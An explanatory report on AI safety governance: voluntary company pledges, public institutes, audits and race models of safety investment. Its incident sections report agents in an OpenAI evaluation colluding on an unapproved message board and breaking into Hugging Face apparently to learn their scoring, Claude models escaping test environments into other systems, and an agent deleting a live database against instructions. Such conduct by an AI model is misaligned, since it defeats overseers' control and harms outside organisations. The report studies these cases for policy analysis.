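# Public bodies and multi-stakeholder research in generative AI safety

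## What is safety work on generative AI, and who does it?

Generative AI is software that learns patterns from large collections of examples and uses them to produce text, code, images, sound or video. ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in November 2022, made the technology familiar to the public. Many newer products are agents, which take a goal from the user, plan the steps and operate other software with little supervision. Safety work is the research and practical effort to prevent generative AI systems from causing harm, whether through misuse or their own errors.

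A few companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable models and do much of the research on making them safe. Cost is a major reason the group is so small. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. That cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

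Governments, universities, charities, smaller developers and organisations that use AI could share the safety work. The argument over whether they should is about who has to make commitments, how much those commitments would reduce a country's or startup's ability to compete, and how to weigh the harm from misuse against the gains in productivity.

### Models and the organisations around them

A model starts out as a network of numerical parameters, called weights, with arbitrary values. In the first stage of training, the developer has a language model predict the next word in enormous quantities of text and adjusts the weights when it gets the word wrong. A second stage, post-training, refines the model, for instance by rewarding answers that human reviewers prefer. The developer then connects the model to other software, such as a chat window and content filters, and releases the combined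 system. Predicting the next word is a different task from giving accurate and helpful answers, and some safety problems arise from this difference.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so a model can lose the label as better ones appear. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, defines the frontier by capability and sets no threshold for size or computing power. Some regulators use thresholds of training compute, which are easier to apply but may become outdated. Developers now also improve results by letting a finished model compute for longer before it answers, and training thresholds do not count this extra computation.

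An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Open source is a stricter term that also covers things like the training data and code. A closed model stays on servers that its developer controls or licenses, and users reach it through a website or a programming interface. The developer of a closed model can watch for abuse, block an account or withdraw the model. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, and users can remove its safeguards fairly easily, but outside researchers can examine it without asking permission.

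A developer trains or adapts a model. Under Bengio and colleagues' definition, a startup that modifies another company's model to build a product is a "downstream" developer. A deployer uses a model in its own work or product without having trained it. For example, a bank is a deployer if it pays for a model and uses it to draft replies to customers. Google is both a developer and a deployer.

### Five kinds of safety work

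Alignment research tries to make a model's behaviour match what people intend. Training can fail to achieve this in ways that benchmarks, the field's standardised tests, do not detect. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers further trained language models to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories, agreeing with users' false beliefs and offering unsafe medical advice. They still scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable models did.

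Evaluations of dangerous capabilities measure what a model could help someone do. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, compared the hacking abilities of open-weight and closed models. Two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If the gap stays this short, restricting a closed model's cyber abilities will be effective for perhaps half a year before a comparable model is free to download. Other evaluations use human volunteers. One group attempts a task with the model, and another attempts it with, for example, only an internet connection. The difference between their results estimates marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools make possible.

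Safeguards against misuse are meant to stop people from getting dangerous help. A developer can train a model to refuse certain requests, screen its inputs and outputs, or keep hazardous material out of its training data. Researchers have shown that this last method can prevent a model from learning about biological threats. Refusals are less dependable, since rewording a harmful request in the past tense has been enough to get round them.

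Monitoring after release is meant to catch failures that testing missed. Qiao and colleagues describe a case from July 2025 in which an agent on an online coding platform deleted a company's live business database, although the user had asked it to pause changes. The platform then quickly added protections, including separating the development database from the live one. In a study of more than 300,000 real interactions in a medical setting, models with strong benchmark scores still produced clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses.

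The fifth kind of safety work is preparing society for harm, on the assumption that some of the other four will fail. In the AI Cyber Challenge, a US government competition, leading AI companies worked with the government on AI systems that secure the software behind critical infrastructure. Better defences like these help against attackers whichever model they use, including one whose developer has taken no precautions.

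Each kind of work draws on different resources, and these lie in different hands.

| Kind of work | What it needs | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Weights that researchers can alter; computing power | Leading companies for frontier models; universities for open-weight ones |
| Evaluation of dangerous capabilities | Access to models, ideally before release; specialist testers; sometimes secret information | Leading companies (models); government institutes (secrets); institutes and non-profit evaluators (testers) |
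| Safeguards against misuse | Control over training data and the running service; knowledge of how attackers behave | Developers, with help from outside testers and security agencies |
| Monitoring after release | Usage records, incident reports, data on real outcomes | Developers and deployers |
| Preparing society for harm | Money, legal authority, knowledge of power grids, hospitals and the like | Governments, infrastructure operators, charities |

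Besides having more money, the companies know what data they trained on, what went wrong during development and how a model did in internal tests. They keep much of this to themselves, sometimes for good reasons such as security. They also have internal models more capable than any the public can use. Qiao and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot easily tell from a company's statements alone whether it has fully put its safeguards in place.

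Government institutes come closest to matching the companies in staff and equipment. The AI Security Institute reports more than 100 technical staff, substantial computing resources and priority access to top models. Its American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) explains that the federal government has adopted "super intelligence" as its word for AI in general. The center's name therefore does not mean that it tests only machines cleverer than people. States can also draw on classified knowledge, which companies mostly cannot. A chemist who knows where real weapons programmes got stuck can judge whether a model's advice would have helped, but usually may not discuss the matter with an AI company.

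Universities have the widest range of expertise and no product to sell, but they often lack the computing power to study training methods at the scale companies do. Non-profit evaluators are smaller and more specialised. METR, an American non-profit, measures the length of tasks an AI agent can complete, based on how long they would take a human expert. Outside testers often get less access than a company's own staff, though they may notice things the staff do not.

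Standards bodies help testers agree on methods, though they hold no models and run few tests themselves. Without that agreement, the same model can look safe or unsafe depending on which risk categories, benchmarks and attack exercises the tester picks. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology already publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risk. Three leading companies are also exploring a standards body of their own, modelled on the self-regulatory organisation that oversees American brokers, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

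Deployers tend to be overlooked, although they often see a failure first. A bank or hospital that deploys an agent knows what permissions it gave the agent, what the agent did and who was harmed. The model's developer may learn of the incident only if somebody reports it.

### What a commitment can consist of

Calls for more commitment to AI safety can mean four rather different things: money, access, conduct or legal duty.

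Funding for safety work pays for researchers, computing power and grants. AISI has awarded seed grants of up to £200,000 each, up to £4 million in total, for projects that protect societal systems. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit attached to OpenAI, has pledged $25 billion to causes that include technical work on resilience to AI, but it is unclear how much will go to that work. Bengio and colleagues consider the known spending on resilience small compared with overall investment in AI, citing the $33.9 billion that private investors put into generative AI in 2024.

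Access means letting outsiders examine a model, its training records or data on its use. A public body can lose access without losing funding. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the White House asked the two companies to hold new models back from British testers so that it could first make sure that US systems were secure. The administration had reversed the request by mid-October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which relayed the news from the Telegraph newspaper. The dispute concerned AISI's access to unreleased American models, not its budget or staff.

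Commitments on conduct are undertakings about how an organisation will behave, and some are much more specific than others. The Dumfries House Principles are at the loose end, calling for humans to remain responsible for the most consequential decisions. King Charles launched them with Nvidia, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and others, and they do not aim to prescribe a system of regulation, according to The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026). The accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is more specific. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a four-point plan centred on independent audits and internal controls. The accord now has dates attached, but no law enforces them.

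A legal duty differs from the other three because a court or regulator can act when somebody breaks it. The EU's AI Act sets obligations for uses of AI according to their risk, and China requires labels on AI-generated content. Law can also secure the other three, since a statute could impose a levy, compel a company to open a model to testers or make a voluntary audit compulsory. A legal duty can still be less demanding than a voluntary pledge, for example when the statute requires only a published document and the pledge names an auditor and a deadline.

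### Chronology, 2023 to December 2026

International summits led the early work, and the first of them commissioned the assessment that Bengio and colleagues produce. The United Nations was also working on AI safety during this period, and *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) traces that work together with the early national rules. A series of declarations and pledges followed in the autumn of 2026, reported in *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

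- July 2023: China issues interim rules for generative AI services.
- November 2023: The UK hosts the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park.
- May 2024: Governments and companies meet again in Seoul.
- August 2024: The EU's AI Act enters into force, with most duties to apply later.
- November 2024: The US launches the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.
- January 2025: The first *International AI Safety Report* appears.
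- February 2025: France hosts the third summit, and the UK renames its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.
- August 2025: The UN General Assembly creates a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI.
- February 2026: The second *International AI Safety Report* appears, and India hosts the AI Impact Summit.
- July 2026: The UN's Global Dialogue meets in Geneva.
- 29 September 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia sign the White House accord.
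- October 2026: The US drops its reported objection to early British testing of American models.
- November 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral sign the Paris Call, which the French safety group CeSIA calls toothless.
- 3 December 2026: The White House publishes deadlines for the accord, including external auditors by 31 December.
- 4 December 2026: The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, publishes the Dumfries House Principles.

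## What have the leading companies promised, and have they kept it?

Since 2023 the leading companies have signed four main safety pledges: the White House commitments of July 2023, the Seoul commitments of May 2024, a second White House agreement in September 2026 and the Paris Call of November 2026. All four are voluntary public promises that no law enforces as such. The best evidence on whether companies keep them concerns the 2023 pledge. On average, its signers had published evidence of doing about half of what they promised. The two pledges from 2026 are too recent for a similar check.

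### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined in September, among them Nvidia, IBM and Adobe, and Apple followed in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, group the commitments under three aims:

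- To make products safe before release, companies would have their own staff and outsiders attack the models in search of dangers, a practice called red-teaming. They would also share information about risks with governments and with each other.
- To keep systems secure, they would protect unreleased weights from theft and reward outsiders who reported vulnerabilities.
- To earn public trust, they would help people recognise AI-generated content, publish what their models can and cannot do, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer detection.

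At first the pledge covered only models more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2 and every other model then on the market, so a company that trailed the leaders could have released its best model yet without the promises applying to it. In September the White House changed the wording to cover any model more powerful than the company's own most advanced one. The commitments were to last until regulations on the same issues took effect. President Trump later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but that did not cancel the companies' commitments.

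### Did companies keep the 2023 commitments?

The White House set up no way to monitor the pledge, so Wang and colleagues tried to do so from outside. They broke the eight commitments down into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the pledge. The commitment on risks to society, for example, became four questions: whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children. The researchers then looked for evidence in documents that each of the 16 companies had itself published by the end of 2024, and did not count press reports or leaks. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its documents showed that it had done what it promised, and 0 otherwise.

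The 16 companies averaged 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Early signers tended to score higher. The six highest scorers all signed in the July 2023 round, while Apple was the only company in the last round. Those six (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon) were also the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for sharing safety practices. Each of them scored at least 60%, so the other ten averaged less than 50%.

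Signing early and belonging to the forum overlap almost completely in these data, since Inflection was the only first-round signer outside the forum. The scores therefore cannot show whether either one made companies behave better. Membership may also have earned points directly, because two of the 30 indicators are about a forum or similar mechanism for sharing information. A company that trains frontier models also has more to report than one that mostly builds on other companies' models.

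Companies did worst on protecting model weights. Anyone who steals the weights of a closed model can use it as freely as an open-weight one. The pledge covered cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights. The average score was 17%, or about 8 points out of a possible 48. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia.

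A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that the company did nothing. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. Companies also have a decent reason not to describe in detail how they guard their weights, since that would help thieves. Some of the eleven hardly develop models and have little to guard. The 17% is therefore rather weak evidence that weights were badly protected, and much stronger evidence that outsiders had almost no way of telling at the end of 2024.

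High scores may overstate how well a company behaves, because companies decide what to publish, and a firm with thorough documents but careless practice would still do well. The scores also can't show that the pledge changed anything. OpenAI had outside experts attack GPT-4 to find its weaknesses before releasing it in March 2023, four months before it promised the White House it would do this kind of testing. Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges define what counts as fulfilment, fit the promises to each company's role, and let the public verify the result. Companies could help the public do so by publishing a report, six months after signing, on what they did about each promise.

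### The Seoul commitments of 2024

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They were more international than the White House signers and included Samsung and Naver from South Korea, Mistral from France and Zhipu AI from China. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025. In it, the company would set the thresholds at which a model's risks become intolerable and explain how it would keep risks below them. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

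This pledge is easier to check than the 2023 one, at least on the surface, because a framework either exists or does not. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. The promise to hold back a dangerous model is harder to check, because each company chooses its own thresholds, judges for itself whether a model has crossed them and can rewrite the framework later. *The path for federal frontier AI governance*, a policy paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, includes the allegation that developers backslid on safety commitments in the year before publication and reinterpreted requirements they had set for themselves.

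### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was evaluating its agents' cybersecurity skills when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The evaluator METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on a message board that OpenAI had not approved. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently mostly to learn how OpenAI was scoring the evaluation.

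OpenAI had the best score in the study by Wang and colleagues, which covered a period ending a year and a half before the break-in. The score is compatible with the break-in because the study measured what companies disclosed, not how well they contained their systems, but the break-in shows how little a good disclosure score guarantees. Duball cites a New York Times report, based on company emails, that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months earlier. Executives had pressed for faster testing, which then went ahead without adequate security checks. A safety group and a law firm have since brought a class action over the break-in, arguing that the agents' autonomy does not excuse OpenAI.

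Other companies had similar trouble. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got from a test environment onto the internet and then into other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta had also disclosed a model reaching beyond its test environment. By September, some chief executives were calling for a slowdown in AI development, according to *Read the deal*, the Associated Press report on the White House meeting that followed (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

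### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

The agreement that came out of that meeting, on 29 September, goes by two names: the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it. The text runs to a single page plus signatures, and Mascellino describes four layers of control that companies should set up when they train and deploy frontier models:

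- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from hacking into or otherwise accessing systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
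- An independent committee of the company's board of directors receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Big banks manage financial risk in a similar way, with one group running the controls, others checking them and the board overseeing all of them. The wording about hacking is clearly a response to the summer's incidents. Government testers have no role in any of the four layers; their work on new models is covered separately by Executive Order 14409.

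*How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the idea for the pledge to a conversation that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta and one of the signers, had at a state dinner the week before the signing. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), which draws on Gold's account and a separate one in Politico, reports that Zuckerberg sat next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, at the dinner. Zuckerberg then talked to Jensen Huang of Nvidia and circulated a draft before the White House lunch. Huang and administration officials helped to shape the text.

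Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos both attended the lunch. Both companies had been among the first to sign in 2023. This matters because they develop their own models and run much of the cloud computing that other developers use to train and sell theirs. No smaller developer signed either.

The companies face no penalty if they break the agreement. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI firms should police themselves. The agreement does mention that turning its measures into law might eventually make sense, but those present seem to have interpreted this differently. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic head Dario Amodei called the pact only "a start". Trump's AI adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety and, in Basu's view, treated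 the matter as finished.

The original text also had no dates. A White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, took on the follow-up. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported in October that the task force had told AI companies to report incidents, and that it would not tolerate a failure to take responsibility. On 3 December the White House published deadlines that the task force had agreed with the six companies. The list has SpaceX in place of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX.

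| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a dated plan for its technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum in-house standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to convene an independent board committee that checks compliance |

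The dates make the agreement much easier to check than the 2023 pledge, but most of them are deadlines for setting things up. A company has to hire its auditor by the end of December but, as Stan points out, there is no deadline for finishing the audit. A company could meet every deadline in the table before anyone from outside had tested any of its controls. Companies also only have to "aim" for the board meeting.

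### The Paris Call of November 2026

Six weeks after the White House signing, France's president, Emmanuel Macron, secured a pledge from a different group. Stanciuc reports that ten companies and six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signers promised shutdown mechanisms, outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents.

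Sharing alerts could be the most useful of these. Several companies' models escaped their test environments in 2026, and a developer that learns quickly how one model got out can check its own systems for the same weakness. But the Paris Call has no deadlines and no common limit on acceptable risk, and the words "where appropriate" let each company decide when outside testing is needed. Those gaps support CeSIA's complaint that the pledge is toothless.

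OpenAI and Anthropic signed both the White House agreement and the later Paris Call. Microsoft signed only the Paris Call, and Google and Meta signed only the White House agreement. The US and Chinese governments did not sign the Paris Call. In December, several of the same companies endorsed the Dumfries House Principles. LaCasse describes these in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* as ten core principles that took about two months to negotiate, and lists Microsoft among the signers.

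| Pledge | Companies | Main promise | Deadline or outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023 | 7 at first, later 16 | Eight commitments on testing, security and public trust | None |
| Seoul, 2024 | 16 at first | Publish risk thresholds and hold back models that would exceed them | Frameworks due by February 2025 |
| Joint Commitment, September 2026 | 6 | Internal controls, external audit and board oversight | Auditors hired by 31 December 2026 |
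| Paris Call, November 2026 | 10 | Shutdown mechanisms, outside testing "where appropriate", incident alerts | None |

### The case for self-regulation

Supporters of voluntary pledges usually argue first that they are fast. In *Starting with private sector commitments* (2023), a statement welcoming the first White House pledge, the Center for Data Innovation argued that governments and companies can create and refine such commitments much faster than laws. The Joint Commitment went from dinner conversation to signature in about a week, while Congress is at an impasse. Duball reports that Johnson thinks technological change has made an earlier House task force's legislative proposals obsolete. A law written around the models of 2024 might have become obsolete too.

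Another argument is that the companies know far more than outsiders about their own models. Trump made a similar point when he told reporters how hard it is for outsiders to get into such complex models.

Wang and colleagues, who are critical of how the 2023 pledge turned out, accept that companies can try different ways of meeting a voluntary commitment and can follow the same practice in countries with different laws. Companies can also pursue goals other than minimizing legal risk. A developer worried mainly about fines may run the tests its lawyers can defend most easily, even where its engineers would choose others.

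In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) considers the commitment in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, but notes that other questions about governing frontier AI remain open. In an opinion piece written before the signing, Londono had warned that rigid rules could stifle a fast-moving technology before people fully understand its benefits. On this view, more powerful models will inevitably bring more risk, so a government that tightens its rules now will probably tighten them again with each new generation.

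These arguments are stronger against detailed technical rules, which do go out of date and which outsiders may well get wrong, than against a simple duty to allow independent checks. Agreeing to a commitment quickly also doesn't mean that companies will act on it quickly. The six companies agreed on the text of the Joint Commitment in a week, then took more than two months to set dates for it.

### The objections

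A company that breaks a voluntary pledge risks little more than embarrassment, and only if someone notices. According to Wang and colleagues, a company can avoid a pledge by declining to sign, signing and doing nothing, doing part of what it promised, or acting in a way that nobody can verify. They also worry that signing makes a company appear to have taken significant action when it has changed nothing. Duball quotes Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, as saying that the only way to reduce the harm is through legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers.

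Another objection concerns who writes the promises. ARI accepts that developers' technical knowledge should inform federal rules, but argues that those who might benefit from weak oversight cannot write the rules that bind them. This objection applies quite well to the Joint Commitment, since the head of one signatory drafted it and the head of another rallied support. White House officials contributed to the text, but the administration opposes federal legislation on AI, so they had little reason to press for tougher terms.

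The dispute over auditors is likely to matter most in the coming months. Under the Joint Commitment, each company chooses and pays its own auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the text does not define who is qualified to do the work, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore both comply even if their audits differed greatly in quality. One might have its controls assessed by the firm that designed them. Another might agree to an audit too narrow to cover the biggest risks, then present a favourable report as an endorsement of the whole system.

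Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells this kind of audit. The article's remedies, such as minimum qualifications, independent quality reviews and, where appropriate, accreditation, would tend to favour established firms like Schellman over newcomers, which is a reason to be careful about them. But the gap is real, and anyone can confirm it by reading a one-page document.

Like AI companies, listed companies hire and pay the firms that audit them. This does not make the audits of their accounts worthless, but American law limits the arrangement. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned more from the energy company for consulting and other services than for the audit itself. After Enron collapsed, Congress barred auditors from selling many such services to the companies they audit and created a public board to inspect their work. No equivalent ban or board exists for AI auditors. They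 will report to a committee of the company's own directors, and publishing their findings is not one of the four layers.

One clear advantage of company-hired auditors is that a contract can give them confidential access to training records, internal models and staff, which outside researchers rarely get. Desai argues that the work needs both technical evaluators, who understand how models behave under attack, and assurance professionals, who know how to test whether an organisation's controls work. Few firms have both. Cost is also a problem, because an audit regime that only the largest companies can afford would leave the rest of the market unchecked.

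The signers agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and three of them are exploring an industry standards body. That body could supply the missing definitions, but the companies would then be deciding what makes their own auditors independent.

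## Would companies left to themselves do enough safety research?

AI companies would do some safety research even if nobody made them, because a model that leaks customers' data or breaks into other firms' computers is bad for business. But they would probably do less than society needs, because rivals and the public get much of the benefit without paying for it, and a company that takes extra time over safety may fall behind one that does not.

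### Safety research as a public good

A public good, such as street lighting, is something that many people can use at once without using it up, and that its producer can't easily stop others from using. Published safety research fits this definition well. If a company finds a better way to detect deception in a model and publishes the method, its competitors can use it too. The company pays the whole cost but gets only part of the benefit, so it may turn down projects whose benefit to society far exceeds their cost.

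Suppose that a project would save each of six developers $4 million, perhaps because they would have fewer incidents to clean up after, and would leave the public $100 million better off. The total benefit is $124 million. Who would pay for it depends on the cost:

- At $10 million, no company would pay for the project alone, since it would spend $10 million to save $4 million. A consortium of all six would save $24 million. If the members split the bill equally, each would pay about $1.7 million and come out about $2.3 million ahead.
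- At $50 million, even the consortium would lose $26 million. The project is still worth doing, because the total benefit is more than twice the cost, but only public money will fund it.

Even the cheaper project could go unfunded. Any three of the companies would save $12 million between them, enough to cover the cost, so each has a reason to hold back and hope others will pay.

The example assumes that everyone knows these figures in advance, which is never true of research. It also assumes that whoever does the work publishes it and earns nothing extra from it. A real company might keep the results secret and advertise its product as safer, which would increase its own share of the benefit and reduce everyone else's.

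The example also assumes that companies do not pay for the harm they cause the public. If courts made them pay for half of the $100 million, the six companies' savings would rise from $24 million to $74 million, and the $50 million project would save them more than it cost. Liability helps least with the worst disasters, though, because a company cannot pay more in damages than it owns. Nobody has measured the real figures, so the example shows how underfunding could happen but not how bad it is.

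### The race model

A race can make companies skimp on safety even when they would suffer from a disaster themselves. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, set out a simple mathematical model of this:

1. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random level of skill between zero and some maximum.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1.
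3. A team's score is its skill minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. Caution therefore slows a team down.
4. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI causes no disaster. At a level of 1 there is no risk, and at 0 disaster is certain.
5. Each team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. The value of a rival's safe victory depends on what the model calls enmity. At zero enmity, a team is just as happy for a rival to win. At an enmity of 1, a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

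The solution is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team could do better by changing only its own choice. If the teams know nobody's skill, including their own, each one chooses a safety level equal to the maximum skill divided by the product of the number of teams and the enmity, capped at 1.

With a maximum skill of 3 and an enmity of 1, two teams would both choose full safety. Six teams would each choose a safety level of 3 ÷ 6 = 0.5, so the race would end in disaster half the time. A team's caution only makes a difference if that team wins, which is less likely with more rivals. If enmity fell to 0.5, the six teams would choose full safety. A higher maximum skill has the same effect, because cutting corners is then less likely to change who wins.

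*Racing to the precipice* also finds that information makes the race more dangerous, a result its abstract calls surprising. When all the teams can see each other's skill, the leader is only as cautious as its lead allows, because if it were any more careful, the runner-up would gain by overtaking it. At an enmity of 1, a team that is 0.1 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.1, which means a 90% chance of disaster.

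The model fits today's industry poorly in some ways. It has one race and one winner, while real companies sell competing products at the same time and release new AI models every few months. A careless company can lose customers or face a lawsuit long before anyone wins. The teams in the model also cannot make agreements or check that rivals keep them.

### Can rivals cooperate?

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, argue that companies can escape this kind of trap under the right conditions. They identify five that help:

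- **High trust:** each company expects the others to be careful.
- **Shared upside:** all of them gain a lot if all are careful.
- **Shared downside:** all of them lose a lot if none is.
- **Low exposure:** a careful company loses little if a rival cuts corners.
- **Low advantage:** a company gains little by cutting corners while its rivals are careful.

If these conditions hold, each company's best choice is to be careful, as long as it expects the others to be careful too. Some of the obstacles may just be false beliefs. Askell and colleagues recommend correcting the belief that developers can safely ignore safety risks, and discouraging an unwarranted focus on beating rivals when absolute gains and losses matter more.

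This reply is consistent with the finding that information is dangerous, because the two are about different kinds of information. A company hurries when it knows that a rival is only slightly behind, but it can more easily delay a model to fix its security when it knows that the rival has really done so. Outside checks on safety could therefore help even if companies kept their technical advances secret.

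Of the five conditions, a shared downside is the easiest to find in the industry today, because a bad enough accident at one company would hurt every company. Low exposure is much harder to achieve when the leading companies are so closely matched.

### Amodei's calls to slow down

In September 2026 the head of one of the leading companies called for this kind of cooperation in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons for slowing the improvement of AI models. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked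 computers.

Amodei had thought that calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. With current models, an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. The plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its own employees. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals.
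2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support for legal reasons.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably, according to Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*

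Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, followed this up in November with an outline for legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic had also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the security of model weights and alignment. No security incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable.

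The delay is evidence that a company will sometimes give up time for safety without a law requiring it. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the delay is also consistent with the race model, in which a leader can use part of its lead to be cautious. A company with a lead of a few months can't do this often unless its rivals slow down too.

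One company's delay also does little to slow the whole industry. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The group thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement. Anthropic itself said earlier that a pause by one lab would change which lab was ahead without creating the wider deliberation that is missing, according to Downes (2026) in a commentary on *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

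Karpf agrees with Amodei about the dangers of a commercial race but questions whether the industry should police itself. At the time, Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public, which is a good reason for somebody else to decide whether it is going slowly enough. Amodei's proposals could still be right, and a company trying to avoid all regulation would be unlikely to ask for this much.

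### The case for relying on companies

Companies can study their own models on a scale that outsiders cannot match. When Anthropic investigated the four cases in which Claude got into other organisations' systems, it searched about 481 million transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), an automated scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed them. The search found the same four incidents again and no others as severe. A university would have needed both the transcripts and a great deal of computing power to do this.

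Companies also do influential safety research. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared publications from five leading companies and six American universities. About 16% of the companies' generative AI papers covered safety and reliability, against 12% of the universities'. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for this work than any of the six universities.

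Commercial interests can favour safety too. Customers do not want an agent that deletes their database, and safety can help a company hire. Amodei asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, the other companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Amodei calls this a "race to the top", in which companies copy each other's safety practices and published methods. So Anthropic's plan includes letting rivals use its safety research. In the worked example, a company would get more than its $4 million, because a reputation for safety would bring it staff and customers.

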